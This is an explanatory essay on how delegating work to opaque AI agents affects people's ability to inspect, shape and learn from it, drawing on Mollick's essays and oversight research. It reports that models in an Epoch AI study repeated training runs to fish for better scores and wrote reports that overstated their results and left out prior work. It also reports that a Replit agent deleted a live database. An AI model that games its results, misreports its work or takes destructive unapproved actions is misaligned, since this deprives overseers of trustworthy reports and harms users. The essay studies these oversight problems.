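# How human agency and skill change when people receive AI work they cannot inspect or shape

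## From guiding an AI to receiving its finished work

For several years after chatbots came into wide use, most people worked with artificial intelligence (AI) in small steps. They asked for a paragraph or a few lines of code, read the result, corrected it and asked again. Newer systems can take a short description and return a finished report, spreadsheet or working program minutes or hours later. The person who asked often cannot see how the system did the work and has no say in the choices made along the way. Researchers have begun to measure how this affects people's skills, and there is much debate about how it affects their control over work they still have to answer for.

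One example is an isochrone map that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 made in June 2026 for Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. Wharton's *Ethan Mollick* page lists his field as the effects of AI on work, entrepreneurship and education. Mollick had early access to the model and described what happened in his online newsletter, *One Useful Thing*. An isochrone map shows how far a traveller can get from a place in a given time, and the first one, from 1881, covered journeys from London. In a few sentences, he asked for a map that would let him pick a city and see travel times based on real data, counting flights, the trip to and from the airport, trains, driving and walking. He also asked for an unusual design. The model proposed the look of the 1881 map, and he agreed.

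The model then worked alone for several hours. It started other AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal without instructions for each step. These agents collected more than 2,200 flights, rail timetables for countries from France to Japan, and road speeds by country from academic papers. The model wrote code while they searched, then started more agents to test it. Mollick noticed on the map that the times for remote places such as Greenland were only estimates, and he told the model to get real ones. It had groups of agents research the times and challenge one another's results, and they found out how often ships sail to Pitcairn Island and how to get from Ottawa to Grise Fiord in the Canadian Arctic. No earlier model he had tried had made even a halfway useful map of this kind.

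Mollick had decided very little. He chose the subject, approved a style, complained about Greenland and later made a few suggestions. Without consulting him, the model made the hundreds of smaller judgements a travel map depends on, such as how long to allow at an airport or what to do where a timetable is missing. He had a transcript of the session and thought it worth a look, but it omitted the details of how the model reached its decisions, and he judged the whole process too long to be worth following.

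### Co-intelligence, wizards and patrons

Two years earlier, Mollick had given quite different advice in *Co-Intelligence* (2024), his book about chatbots. *On Working with Wizards* (Mollick, 2025) summarizes that advice as treating the AI like an intern or co-worker, correcting its errors, checking its work, developing ideas with it and guiding it in the right direction. One of the book's four rules was "Be the human in the loop" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2024).

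People stayed in that loop partly because they had to. *Choosing to Stay Human* (Mollick, 2026) points out that early chatbots made frequent mistakes and needed long exchanges, so users who stopped paying attention got bad work. Agents remove that friction, and with it much of the reason to stay alert. If Mollick is right, the engagement of the chatbot years was a side effect of weak models, and there is no particular reason to expect it to continue as models improve.

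By September 2025 Mollick was calling the newer systems wizards, based on three trials. He gave NotebookLM, a Google tool that works from documents the user supplies, his book and some 140 newsletter posts, and asked for a video about what had happened in AI since the book. He went through the video several times and found the numbers right. His only real complaint was that it didn't mention his co-authors on a study. Next he gave GPT-5 Pro, a model OpenAI offered only to paying users, the research paper that had launched his academic career, and told it to criticise the methods, work out better ones and apply them. After nine minutes and forty seconds it produced a detailed critique, which identified a small error involving the numbers in two tables. Nobody had noticed the error before, and Mollick confirmed it was real. He could not say how the model had found it, or whether it had really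 run all the analyses it listed. Finally, Claude Opus 4.1 turned a teaching spreadsheet about a desk manufacturer into one about a cheese shop and kept the lesson intact. Mollick would have assumed fewer business days in the year, but he found no factual errors in the spreadsheet.

He could only check these results, and he was unusually well placed to do so because the material was his own writing, paper and class exercise. Someone who asked for the same critique of a stranger's paper would have had much less basis for checking it.

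In June 2026 Mollick changed the metaphor, writing that he now felt closer to a patron, who describes what he wants, pays for it and judges what arrives. "I no longer steer; I commission," he wrote. The map was one of his examples. A larger one was Concord, a program for researchers who have to classify messy human answers, for example by how innovative an idea is, and want to know how far an AI's judgements agree with people's. The work started from a 19-page design document and took nine and a half hours. Mollick then spent about an hour with the program. He found errors and omissions, some of which came from the design he had asked for, had the model correct them, and assumed there were still bugs he could not find quickly. The spreadsheet of the previous autumn had taken minutes. With both the map and Concord, the model's own agents had also done some of the checking, by testing one another's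 work before he saw any of it.

Mollick did not describe this as losing control in the obvious sense, because Fable followed instructions very well and did better the more ambitious they were. Mark Carrigan was more pessimistic in *The declining potential for agency with LLMs*, published the same day. He argued that people can no longer exercise sustained agency over the new models as they could over those of 2025. Carrigan connects this with what he and Milan Sturmer call reducing the burden of articulation, which seems to mean that users have to spell out less and less of what they want. His evidence is Mollick's account and a similar experience of his own, but Mollick's account does not quite support his claim. When Mollick complained about Greenland, he got a better map. He could still change the result, though he had no part in the model's choices while it was making them.

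These essays are an expert's reports of his own use. Mollick chose the tasks, often had early access, compared no groups of users and kept no count of failures, so the essays cannot show how common the patron's position is. *The Twilight of the Chatbots* (Mollick, 2026) cites a study by OpenAI and academic economists of OpenAI's own staff, a quarter of whom had at least four agents running at one time every week. Legal and personnel departments had adopted agents at nearly the same rate as programmers. But an AI company is hardly a typical workplace, and the number of agents running does not show how much their users could see or change.

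### Competence and opacity

Mollick's central claim, from the wizard essay, is that "competence and opacity rise together". It covers two things that are worth pulling apart.

Part of the claim is about the process. Developers train the newer agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and a reward signal strengthens whatever works. No person selects the resulting steps. The user sees at best a summary, and might need to know both programming and business to understand anything fuller. The rest is about the product, where errors become harder to notice as the results improve. Mollick compares this to satellite navigation. A driver with a bad route finds out at the dead end, but a wrong figure in a reanalysed paper can go unnoticed for years. People also most want help with the tasks they are least able to check.

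The point about the product seems sound, because rarer and subtler errors take more searching to find. His own trials give weaker support to the point about the process. Claude summarized its steps, GPT-5 Pro showed less, and NotebookLM showed almost nothing, yet he singled out GPT-5 Pro as the most wizard-like. How much of the process he could see depended on the tool at least as much as on its ability, and people disagree about whether opacity is simply a design choice.

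In a later case, described in *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) had Fable 5.1, a successor to the model behind the map, reconstruct the library of the Italian novelist Umberto Eco in 3D. The model could find no floor plan, so it worked from a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogues, and placed about 5,000 identified books among 27,000 shelf slots. It marked each book as certain, a guess or unknown, and drew fog over the bookcases that no camera had captured. Although this model was stronger, its result was easier to judge than the June map, which did not flag its estimates for Greenland. The same system made the guesses and the labels, so someone would still have to test whether the "certain" labels are reliable.

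In 2025, Mollick drew three recommendations from all this. The first is to decide for each task whether to hand the work over, go back and forth with the AI, or leave the AI out. He thought going back and forth was often better than letting the AI work alone. *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* (Mollick, 2026) describes how he made such a choice for his second book. He drafted every chapter himself and used AI for comments and fact-checking. For the book's website, he gave an agent the text, the cover and a few instructions, then suggested changes. He wrote the chapters himself partly because AI is still poor at long prose, and partly because people buy a book to learn what its author thinks, which would be true however well the models wrote.

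He also advised people to become connoisseurs of output, using AI enough to develop a feel for when it succeeds and when it fails. He admitted this is harder than it sounds, because people build that judgement largely by doing the work, and each task they hand over is practice they miss. Finally, he recommended provisional trust. Since users often cannot verify a result completely, they should ask whether it is useful enough for their purpose. That is sensible for a cheese-shop exercise, but as a general rule it does not account for the harm an undetected error can cause.

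### Agents, agency and skill

The terms in this debate have similar meanings, and people use them interchangeably. *45 Thoughts About Agents* offers a useful test: a system is an agent to the extent that it keeps pursuing its goal when something unexpected happens, rather than just following a fixed script. Claude did this on a small scale with the cheese-shop spreadsheet, where it ran into unexpected errors and twice repaired the file without being asked. Handing a task to such a system is delegation, and the person may also hand over some or all of the choices about how to do it.

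In *Agency and Agents*, Mollick (2026) defines agency as the initiative to act, whether by people or machines. A fuller definition for people is the capacity to set goals and bring about results through one's own choices and actions. The map is a mixed case under this definition, because Mollick set the goal and got something he could hardly have made alone, but he did not make most of the choices that produced it.

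Autonomy means governing one's beliefs, choices and actions by one's own reasons and values. A person can have agency with little autonomy. For example, someone who runs a busy company by adopting whatever an AI recommends gets a lot done, but may govern very little of it by their own reasons.

Skill is the ability to do a task well oneself, without AI. Someone who cannot program does not gain skill by commissioning a program. Expertise is skill in a field together with the judgement to tell good work from bad in it, and Mollick's expertise let him find the flaws in Concord in an hour. Mollick also reports a study of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for delegating programming and other computer work. Software engineers did about as well on coding tasks as members of other professions, and success was associated with experience in the subject of the task. So knowing a field still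 helps when an agent does the work, but the finding concerns people who already had that experience and doesn't show how anyone would acquire it now.

### Inspecting and shaping

Mollick complained that he could not follow how the model made the map and had no say in the process. Inspecting a piece of work means seeing how it was made well enough to judge the steps as well as the result. Shaping it means influencing the choices during the work, not just writing the request beforehand or asking for edits afterwards. A person can be able to do either without the other. An opaque output is a finished result whose production the recipient could not inspect.

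| | Can shape the work | Cannot shape the work |
|---|---|---|
| Can inspect the work | A letter drafted with a chatbot, where the writer revises each paragraph before going on to the next | A research tool that lists every search and source as it runs but takes no instructions until it has finished |
| Cannot inspect the work | A navigation app: the driver can switch on "avoid tolls" halfway and get a new route, without seeing how the app compared the roads | A commissioned result, such as a week's office circulars that come back as a short audio briefing |

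One person can occupy different cells of the table in the same week. In *Mollik's centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers in practice*, Arnold (2026) sorted her own uses of AI as an educator. The circulars are a real example from her work, and she hands them over outright because the volume overwhelms her. Her briefing papers belong in the opposite corner, because she supplies voice notes, past examples and templates, and keeps shaping the document throughout. With interview material and similar data, she does the reading and the first round of coding herself because she wants to know the data before using any AI on it.

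People inspect work mostly to find out whether it is right, but being able to shape it matters even when nothing is wrong. The number of business days in the cheese shop's year was a matter of judgement, and Mollick would have chosen a different one. With a full log of the model's steps, he could have seen the number but would still have had no say in it.

The powers to inspect and to shape AI work both come in degrees. Someone drafting a letter with a chatbot cannot see the computation inside the model, but they see each paragraph before the next one depends on it, which is usually enough for a letter. Each reply is a small finished product, and the writer can shape the whole letter because the next chance to object is only a minute away. Much of the move from co-intelligence to patronage can be seen as a longer wait between these chances, from a minute to nine and a half hours. Users can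 sometimes shorten the wait. One reader of the wizard essay replied that he watches Claude Code's reasoning and actions live and often interrupts when it ignores a failing test.

Mollick had expected people to manage agents, deciding how to divide and organise the work. Models have advanced since the June map, and in *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) conceded in October that he had been wrong, because the agents now do most of the organising too. When he asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to brainstorm topics for his newsletter, it started three agents unprompted. When he sketched three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen agents. Later that month, in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Mollick (2026) described getting a full set of researched charts in minutes from a couple of sentences. He had the AI make many versions, picked some and told it to improve others.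 He warned that people who work this way lose control over exactly what the AI is doing.

Some of the newest personal agents have standing access to their owner's email and accounts and act on what they find there without being asked. One told Mollick that a permit application he had sent to his town had the wrong project number, and it enclosed a draft correction. He had not asked it to check, and he is not entirely sure how it spotted the mistake.

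## Why people often cannot see how the work was done

There are several possible reasons why Mollick could not tell how his agent spotted the wrong project number. The company that made the agent may not have shown him its steps, or may have shown him a summary that left out the important one. The record may have been complete but too long to read, or he may have needed to know planning rules to follow it. Even without these obstacles, the computation inside the model might not correspond to anything he would recognise as a reason. It helps to distinguish these five problems because fixing one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

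### Steps that stay off the screen

An AI agent works in a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as a search query or some code, ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the result to write the next instruction. The provider can store every exchange and decides how many the user sees, so some products show much more of their work than others. The reader of *On Working with Wizards* who watches Claude Code live mostly blames this choice, arguing that an agent is hard to check in direct proportion to how much its designers hide.

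Providers have reasons to hide how AI work was done. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that the market rewards seamless results more than work people can inspect. It is also easier to add a confirmation button than to design a usable account of what an agent has done. Employers sometimes limit workers' control as well. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers. One used an agent that another team had set up and had no say in which model it ran on.

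A provider can remove this source of opacity by showing the steps, and a law or a large customer could require it to. Users can do little on their own. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button doesn't help much if the user can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

### Summaries that differ from what happened

Most agents show some account of their work, such as a plan at the start, a running commentary or a report at the end. The model writes these accounts the same way it writes everything else, and nothing guarantees that they match the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, notes that the displayed reasoning is not necessarily the model's full chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. The study still treats the displayed reasoning as some help in monitoring an agent. One developer interviewed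 by Dhanorkar and colleagues guessed that agents were wrong about their own reasons a tenth of the time, and just as confident when they were wrong. Several developers nevertheless took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done.

A study by the research group Epoch AI shows how much a report can differ from the work behind it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each to invent a better method of post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Epoch then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once Epoch allowed for how much it slowed training. Fable's method brought no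 improvement.

The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, whose scores vary a little by chance. If that variation follows a bell curve, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score, on average, about one and a half standard deviations above the method's true average. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol's write-up did not mention its repeats. Both models also described their methods in detail, though these did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had drawn on.

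Owen and Bye note that these descriptions were not directly untrue. A reader could have confirmed every detail of how a method worked and still misunderstood what the research had achieved. Epoch's researchers had to check every result, and they had the transcripts, in which both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human method, based its own method on it and did not mention it either. The study covered a single task in which the models were struggling to reach a target, so it cannot show how often agents' reports mislead in ordinary use. Owen and Bye also could not tell how much of the behaviour was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

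The best remedy is a record of the files, commands and scores that ordinary software makes as the work happens, because the model does not write it. Asking the model to explain itself again is a poor remedy, and Passi and Singh think it may even do harm, since explanations after the fact can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. The text that Epoch's models wrote during the work revealed much more than their final reports, so running notes probably deserve more trust than a closing summary, though not complete trust.

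### Records too long and fast to read

Even when a full record exists, it can take a long time to read. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a team of five agents that divide up planning, writing code, running it, reading files and browsing the web. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. To find the two names, the agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words that would take about half an hour to read. A job the size of Concord would presumably leave a far longer log.

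Anyone who watches an agent live also has to work out what matters while the plan is changing and the next step is already running. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely tried to do this. At most they glanced over the log, and they noticed trouble mainly from indirect signs such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect this was partly because the developers had already split the work into small pieces they could check afterwards, so the interviews do not show that closer watching would have failed. Checking afterwards was also laborious, because whenever an agent fixed one thing, developers felt they had to review all the code again in case it had changed something else. The interviews took place in mid-2025, mostly with staff of Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

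A shorter record can omit the mistakes a reader needs to find. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a general plan cannot catch a mistake in one command, while a person who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Someone or something has to pick out the steps worth reading, which gets harder as more steps are shown. If an AI model picks them, the user again depends on a summary that may leave out the important part.

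### Steps the reader cannot judge

The laboratory that Passi and Singh observed was testing agents on ordinary computational biology tasks. In one task, the agent was given video data of fruit flies and was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with a small light on and with it off, then average across the flies. Its answer was close enough to the correct one to pass. When the team looked at how the agent had reached it, they found that the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong", because the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group and that fly happened to be close to the average.

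Anyone who could read the code could see that it used one fly, but recognizing this as a mistake also required knowing why biologists care about the differences between flies. Spotting some errors also requires knowledge of the tools. In another task, the agent had to label the moments when a walking fly's leg was on the ground. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. If an agent moves data between them without allowing for this, every label slips by one video frame, but the code runs without an error message and the graph still looks plausible.

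General expertise may not be enough to understand how an agent did its work. One experienced developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that a change as small as a font size took quite a while because an agent had written the code. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) provides firmer evidence, because it compared people's confidence with whether they found defects in an agent's work. The 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but where their oversight failed, they had not produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes they misread the evidence they had. Even with access to the work, they were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal.

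When people cannot follow the work because they do not know the subject, they can solve the problem by learning the subject or bringing in someone who knows it. Showing them more steps will not solve it. A simpler explanation may help, but they then have to trust whoever simplified it.

### Computation without recognisable reasons

A language model produces each word through a vast number of multiplications and additions, using numbers it learned in training. Someone could in principle log every operation, but the log would contain only arithmetic. It would not include the kind of explanation Mollick would have wanted for how GPT-5 Pro found the error in his paper, such as "these two tables disagree".

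Jenna Burrell describes this mismatch in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). One of her examples is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might say a figure is an eight because it has two closed loops, but the network does not break the task into loops and strokes. The philosopher Paul Humphreys describes a similar difficulty with computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, but nobody could find the turbulence or the temperature in it, because the tape would lack the concepts people use to think about water.

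Interpretability research, which looks for structure inside neural networks that people can understand, may narrow this gap. Publishing the model's numbers or reading them more patiently will not. How much the gap matters depends on the task. Someone checking Mollick's travel map needs to know which timetable the model used and how long it allowed at the airport, and can judge both without knowing the arithmetic inside the model. People judge their colleagues' work in much the same way, without examining their brains. The gap is more serious when the work is itself a judgement, such as a rating of how innovative an idea is.

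### Two ways of classifying opacity

Humphreys gives a definition that covers all these cases. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the parts that bear on whether the result is justified. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person could not know all of them, given the kind of being they are. He thought most computer simulations were opaque in this stronger sense because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow.

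Under this definition, a process can be opaque to a customer but transparent to an engineer, and it can become transparent to the customer later. What counts as relevant also varies. In Humphreys's example, one reader needs a step in a mathematical proof that another finds too trivial to include. But the standard for transparency is very high, since a single unknown relevant element makes the whole process opaque. People can often inspect work well enough to judge it while knowing much less.

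Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in machine learning. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third comes from how machine learning works at a useful scale, and includes the mismatch between its mathematics and human reasoning.

| Source of opacity | In Humphreys's terms | In Burrell's terms |
|---|---|---|
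| The provider does not show the steps | Opaque to the user, but not essentially | Secrecy, if the provider withholds them on purpose |
| The summary differs from the work | Opaque, but not essentially if an accurate record exists | No close match |
| The record is too long and fast | Opaque to a busy reader, and essentially so once nobody could get through the relevant parts | Partly a matter of scale |
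| The reader lacks expertise | Opaque until the reader learns enough | Technical illiteracy, extended to knowledge of the subject |
| The computation does not translate into reasons | Essentially opaque, if the internal operations count as relevant | The mismatch with human reasoning |

Misleading summaries do not fit Burrell's scheme well because she was writing about systems such as spam filters, which sort messages without explaining how. Agents write fluent accounts of what they did. A user who reads a confident summary may believe they have seen the work, when seeing no steps would at least have told them that something was missing.

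### A design choice or the price of capability?

Some people think that opacity comes mostly from hidden steps and that better products would largely fix it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives them some support. It analysed 695 publicly reported failures involving AI agents and the people who used or encountered them, and sorted the failures into 12 kinds. All 12 occurred both when a person took part in each of the agent's contributions and when the agent went ahead alone, but they took different forms. The paper concluded that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is set up as well as on the model. In July 2025, for instance, a coding agent from Replit deleted a company founder's live database, and the founder found out only afterwards. The same model would have done less damage if the software had blocked deletions until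 the founder approved them.

Incident reports are incomplete evidence, though. They seldom record what approvals an agent needed or what it did in the background, and they leave out cases where nothing went wrong. The study gives good reason to think settings matter, but it cannot show whether a person could follow a ten-hour job with a better display.

Mollick's remark that competence and opacity rise together is one version of the opposing view. Humphreys argued more generally that computational methods push people away from the centre of science and leave them having to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. People also have a practical reason not to watch agents closely, since they delegate work to save time. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". An agent that can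 work alone for ten hours saves little time if someone spends ten hours watching it. Passi and Singh add that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent and miss the rare failure.

Greater capability does not have to make work more opaque, however. Humphreys himself thought that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now require a simulation, the opacity of that step would disappear. A more capable agent might likewise find a shorter method that is easier to follow, or mark its guesses, as Fable 5.1 did in Eco's library. But people tend to give more capable agents larger jobs, and much of the opacity seems to come from the size of those jobs.

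Samir Passi agrees that design is at fault but doubts that showing more would fix it. He and Singh argue that builders display whatever the system can easily produce, such as a scrolling log of its dealings with other software. Such a log does little to help a person notice that the agent has kept false information. They want "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency, meaning a few cues that let a person recognise a serious failure in time to act. In *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem*, Passi goes further, arguing that effective human oversight of agents is currently infeasible, partly because their work is so hard to observe.

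Ryo, the lead researcher on the fly project, had a cue of the kind they recommend. He plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate when it walks. If the lines did not alternate, something had already gone wrong. This seems much more useful than a log, but the legs would still alternate if every label had slipped by one frame. Ryo also knew what a correct analysis should look like because his team had designed the task as a test, whereas someone who commissions something new may not know which cue to ask for.

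*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that better tools are necessary, but that tools and transparency will not be enough to solve the problem. People rarely engage with every detail of an explanation, and the explanation may be wrong. No interface can fully make up for the fatigue of approving requests all day, or for a user who lacks the ability the job requires. The argument is persuasive, particularly about fatigue, but Passi also co-wrote the laboratory study and the developer interviews, so the agreement between these works is weaker support than agreement between separate groups would be.

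Both sides pay less attention to people who could look at the work but choose not to. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues read and approved every line an agent wrote, because other people's decisions relied on knowing exactly how the code worked and the developer expected to have to explain it in a meeting. Another could also have read the code, but was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that were only for a demonstration and that the developer did not expect to have to explain.

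## Who decides what is done and how it is done

The developer who let an agent build prototypes unchecked gave up both the chance to read its code and many of the choices about what to build. The agent decided, for example, what to include in each prototype and what to do when something failed. An agent makes such choices even when it follows its instructions perfectly, because a request of a few sentences settles only a few questions and the agent has to settle the rest to produce anything.

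### From a goal to a spreadsheet

Suppose a bakery owner asks an agent for a spreadsheet that shows whether she can afford a second shop. She attaches three years of accounts for the first one. She explains that opening the second shop would cost $90,000, that she has $100,000 in the bank, that she lives on the first shop's profits, and that she wants to earn the $90,000 back within two years.

The agent has to decide what information to use. It might average all three years of accounts, although the owner knows that one of those years included a large wedding contract she will not get again. If it then forecasts that the new shop will earn a profit of $4,000 a month, she gets her money back in 22.5 months and the answer is yes. But some of the new shop's customers would probably come from the old one. If that costs the old shop $1,000 a month, the business gains only $3,000 a month, so she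 has to wait 30 months and the answer is no.

The agent also has to make an assumption about how quickly trade will build up. If the new shop loses $2,000 a month for its first six months, the $10,000 the owner has left after opening runs out in five months. A spreadsheet that works in whole years would hide this, because profits later in the year would more than cover the loss. The layout can matter too, because the owner can try other figures if the agent puts the $4,000 in a labelled cell, but she may never find the number if it is inside a formula.

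If she had worked through the same spreadsheet with a bookkeeper, or with a chatbot one step at a time, she would probably have had to think about the old shop's customers when it came time to enter a figure for them. She knows which streets they come from, which is information the agent lacks. Because she never had to consider that figure, the forecast leaves out both her knowledge and her view of how much risk to take. She may not even learn that there was a question, because the finished table doesn't show that a row is missing.

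She would gladly skip most of the other choices, such as the column widths. If the agent asked her about all of them, she might as well build the spreadsheet herself. She only needs to make the few that could change the answer, but it is hard to know beforehand which those are.

### Levels of automation

Engineers worked on a similar problem in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers decide separately how far to automate each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. They described the degree of automation using a ten-level scale based on earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank.

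| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if the person asks |
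| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

A system can be at a different level for each function. The bakery owner's agent chose its information and made its forecast without consulting her, which puts those functions at level 7 or higher. It is only at level 4 for the decision about the second shop, because it suggests an answer and she decides. Although the agent only advises her, it made most of the choices on which its advice depends.

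Making more of the choices themselves does not always help people. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment in which people managed a constantly changing task with different amounts of automation. When the system selected among the options, people had less work and understood the situation better, though performance improved only slightly. When person and system came up with the options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone. But when the system failed, people who had stopped carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

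The ten levels are harder to apply to an agent that makes hundreds of decisions than to a machine that makes a few recognisable ones. Within a minute, an agent may ask a person about one choice, tell them about another and make a third without telling them. The four functions are still useful for checking any claim that a person remains in control, since that person may control only the last function.

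### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

People with the same task and the same AI can divide these choices with it very differently. Steven Randazzo of Warwick Business School and several colleagues, including Mollick, studied 244 junior associates and consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* explains that each participant wrote a memo to the chief executive of a fictional company, recommending which of its three brands should receive a strategic investment. They based their recommendations on invented interview notes and business data. The researchers scored each memo on whether it recommended the correct brand and how persuasive it was.

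The consultants could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, however they liked. The researchers logged nearly 5,000 interactions, about 20 per person, and interviewed the consultants afterwards. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, by four of the researchers (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026), classifies the consultants by two questions: who selects what needs doing, and who determines how to do it? Everyone had the same overall goal, so "what" here has to mean the steps towards it.

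| | Cyborgs | Centaurs | Self-automators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consultants (rounded) | 60% | 14% | 27% |
| Who selected what to do | The person | The person | The AI |
| Who determined how | Largely the AI | The person | The AI |
| Accuracy | Lower than centaurs | Highest | Lower than centaurs |
| Persuasiveness | About the same as centaurs | About the same as cyborgs | Lowest |
| Skill, in the researchers' judgement | New skill in using AI, existing expertise maintained | Deeper knowledge of the field, little new skill in using AI | No gain in either |

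Cyborgs worked with the AI throughout. They broke the problem into parts, gave the AI roles to play, pointed out contradictions and asked it to check its results. Centaurs used the AI for particular jobs, such as explaining an unfamiliar industry or polishing text they had written. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a consultant who asked how to calculate a market's growth rate from 2013 to 2017, then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators copied all the data into a single prompt and finished in one or two exchanges. Of this group, 44% changed nothing in the output and the rest made only superficial edits.

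No consultant let the AI choose the steps but kept control over how to carry them out. Candelon and colleagues infer that professionals who give up control over what to work on also tend to give up control over how. That may be true of writing a memo, but in other work people can keep control over how a task is done without choosing the task. For example, a courier whose app assigns each delivery still decides how to get the parcel up the stairs.

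The cyborgs' accuracy is the most interesting result because they were so active. They did many of the things that AI guides recommend, including asking the model to check its work, but they sometimes accepted a wrong answer because the model defended it confidently. Centaurs intervened less often because they had given the AI less to do. A long conversation with an AI is therefore poor evidence that the person is making the important choices.

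But the consultants chose their own modes, so the study cannot show that working like a centaur makes people more accurate. Consultants who were already confident analysts may have preferred to do the analysis themselves, and might have picked the right brand in any mode. Researchers would have to assign the modes at random to separate the effect of the method from that of the person using it. The study also had only about 34 centaurs. The ranking probably also depends on the model. Doing one's own analysis helps when the AI is often wrong, as GPT-4 could be on this task, but might lower accuracy when the AI is usually right.

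The evidence on skill is weaker still. The researchers inferred changes in skill from the logs and interviews, and did not test what the consultants could do without AI before and after the task. The study is therefore better evidence of who had a chance to learn than of how much they learned. A consultant who asked for a growth-rate formula and used it had a chance to learn it, but may have forgotten it a month later. Those who pasted in the data and submitted the answer quite plausibly learned little.

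Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, suspects that self-automators are more common in ordinary offices than in the study, because these consultants were diligent and knew researchers were watching. The tools have also changed. Consultants using GPT-4 had to choose to hand over everything at once, but that is the ordinary way to work with an agent, so anyone who wants to be a centaur has to hold some of the task back.

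### How much control people want

Giving people a little control over an algorithm can make them much more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts, and participants knew that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They earned a bonus for accuracy, and most had to choose between the model's predictions and their own.

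In the first study, of 288 people, 32% chose the model when they could not change its predictions, compared with 76% when they could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions. The second study, of 816 people, varied how far participants could move the predictions. When they could not change them, 47% chose the model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when the limit was 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. Participants wanted some control, but there was no statistically significant difference between these three limits.

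A limit of two percentiles gives a person real but very small influence over the final number. If the model predicts 60 for a student whose true rank is 77.5, the person can raise the prediction only to 62, which is still 15.5 too low. They cannot add another fact to the nine the model uses or reduce the weight of any of them. People with this option predicted more accurately than people without it, mainly because more of them used the model, which was better at the task than they were.

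In a third study, of 818 people, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned each participant a method for a first round of predictions. Participants who could adjust the model were more satisfied than those who had to accept its numbers, and limiting the adjustments made no difference to their satisfaction. Everyone then chose a method for a second round. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. Having some control in the first round seems to have made people more willing to give it up in the second. The researchers mention another possible explanation, which is that people who could not adjust the model had made no predictions of their own, so they never found out how inaccurate they would have been.

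These experiments involved single numbers, so the percentages may not apply to agents, which make many connected choices. But the experiments do show that satisfaction is poor evidence of control. A company could keep its users satisfied by letting them restyle every chart while its agent made every choice that affects the conclusion. A better test of control is whether the result would have been materially different if the person had chosen differently. The bakery owner has control by this test if she can change the one cell that holds the monthly profit.

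In human-computer interaction research, Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) make a related distinction between agency and control in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, a review of 134 papers. By agency they mean starting an action and experiencing oneself as directing it towards a goal, and by control they mean the concrete means of carrying it out. They group controls by whether they apply to the input, the system's actions, the output or later feedback. A person who commissions finished work loses most of the controls over the system's actions but keeps those over input and output, which may be why commissioning can feel like being in charge.

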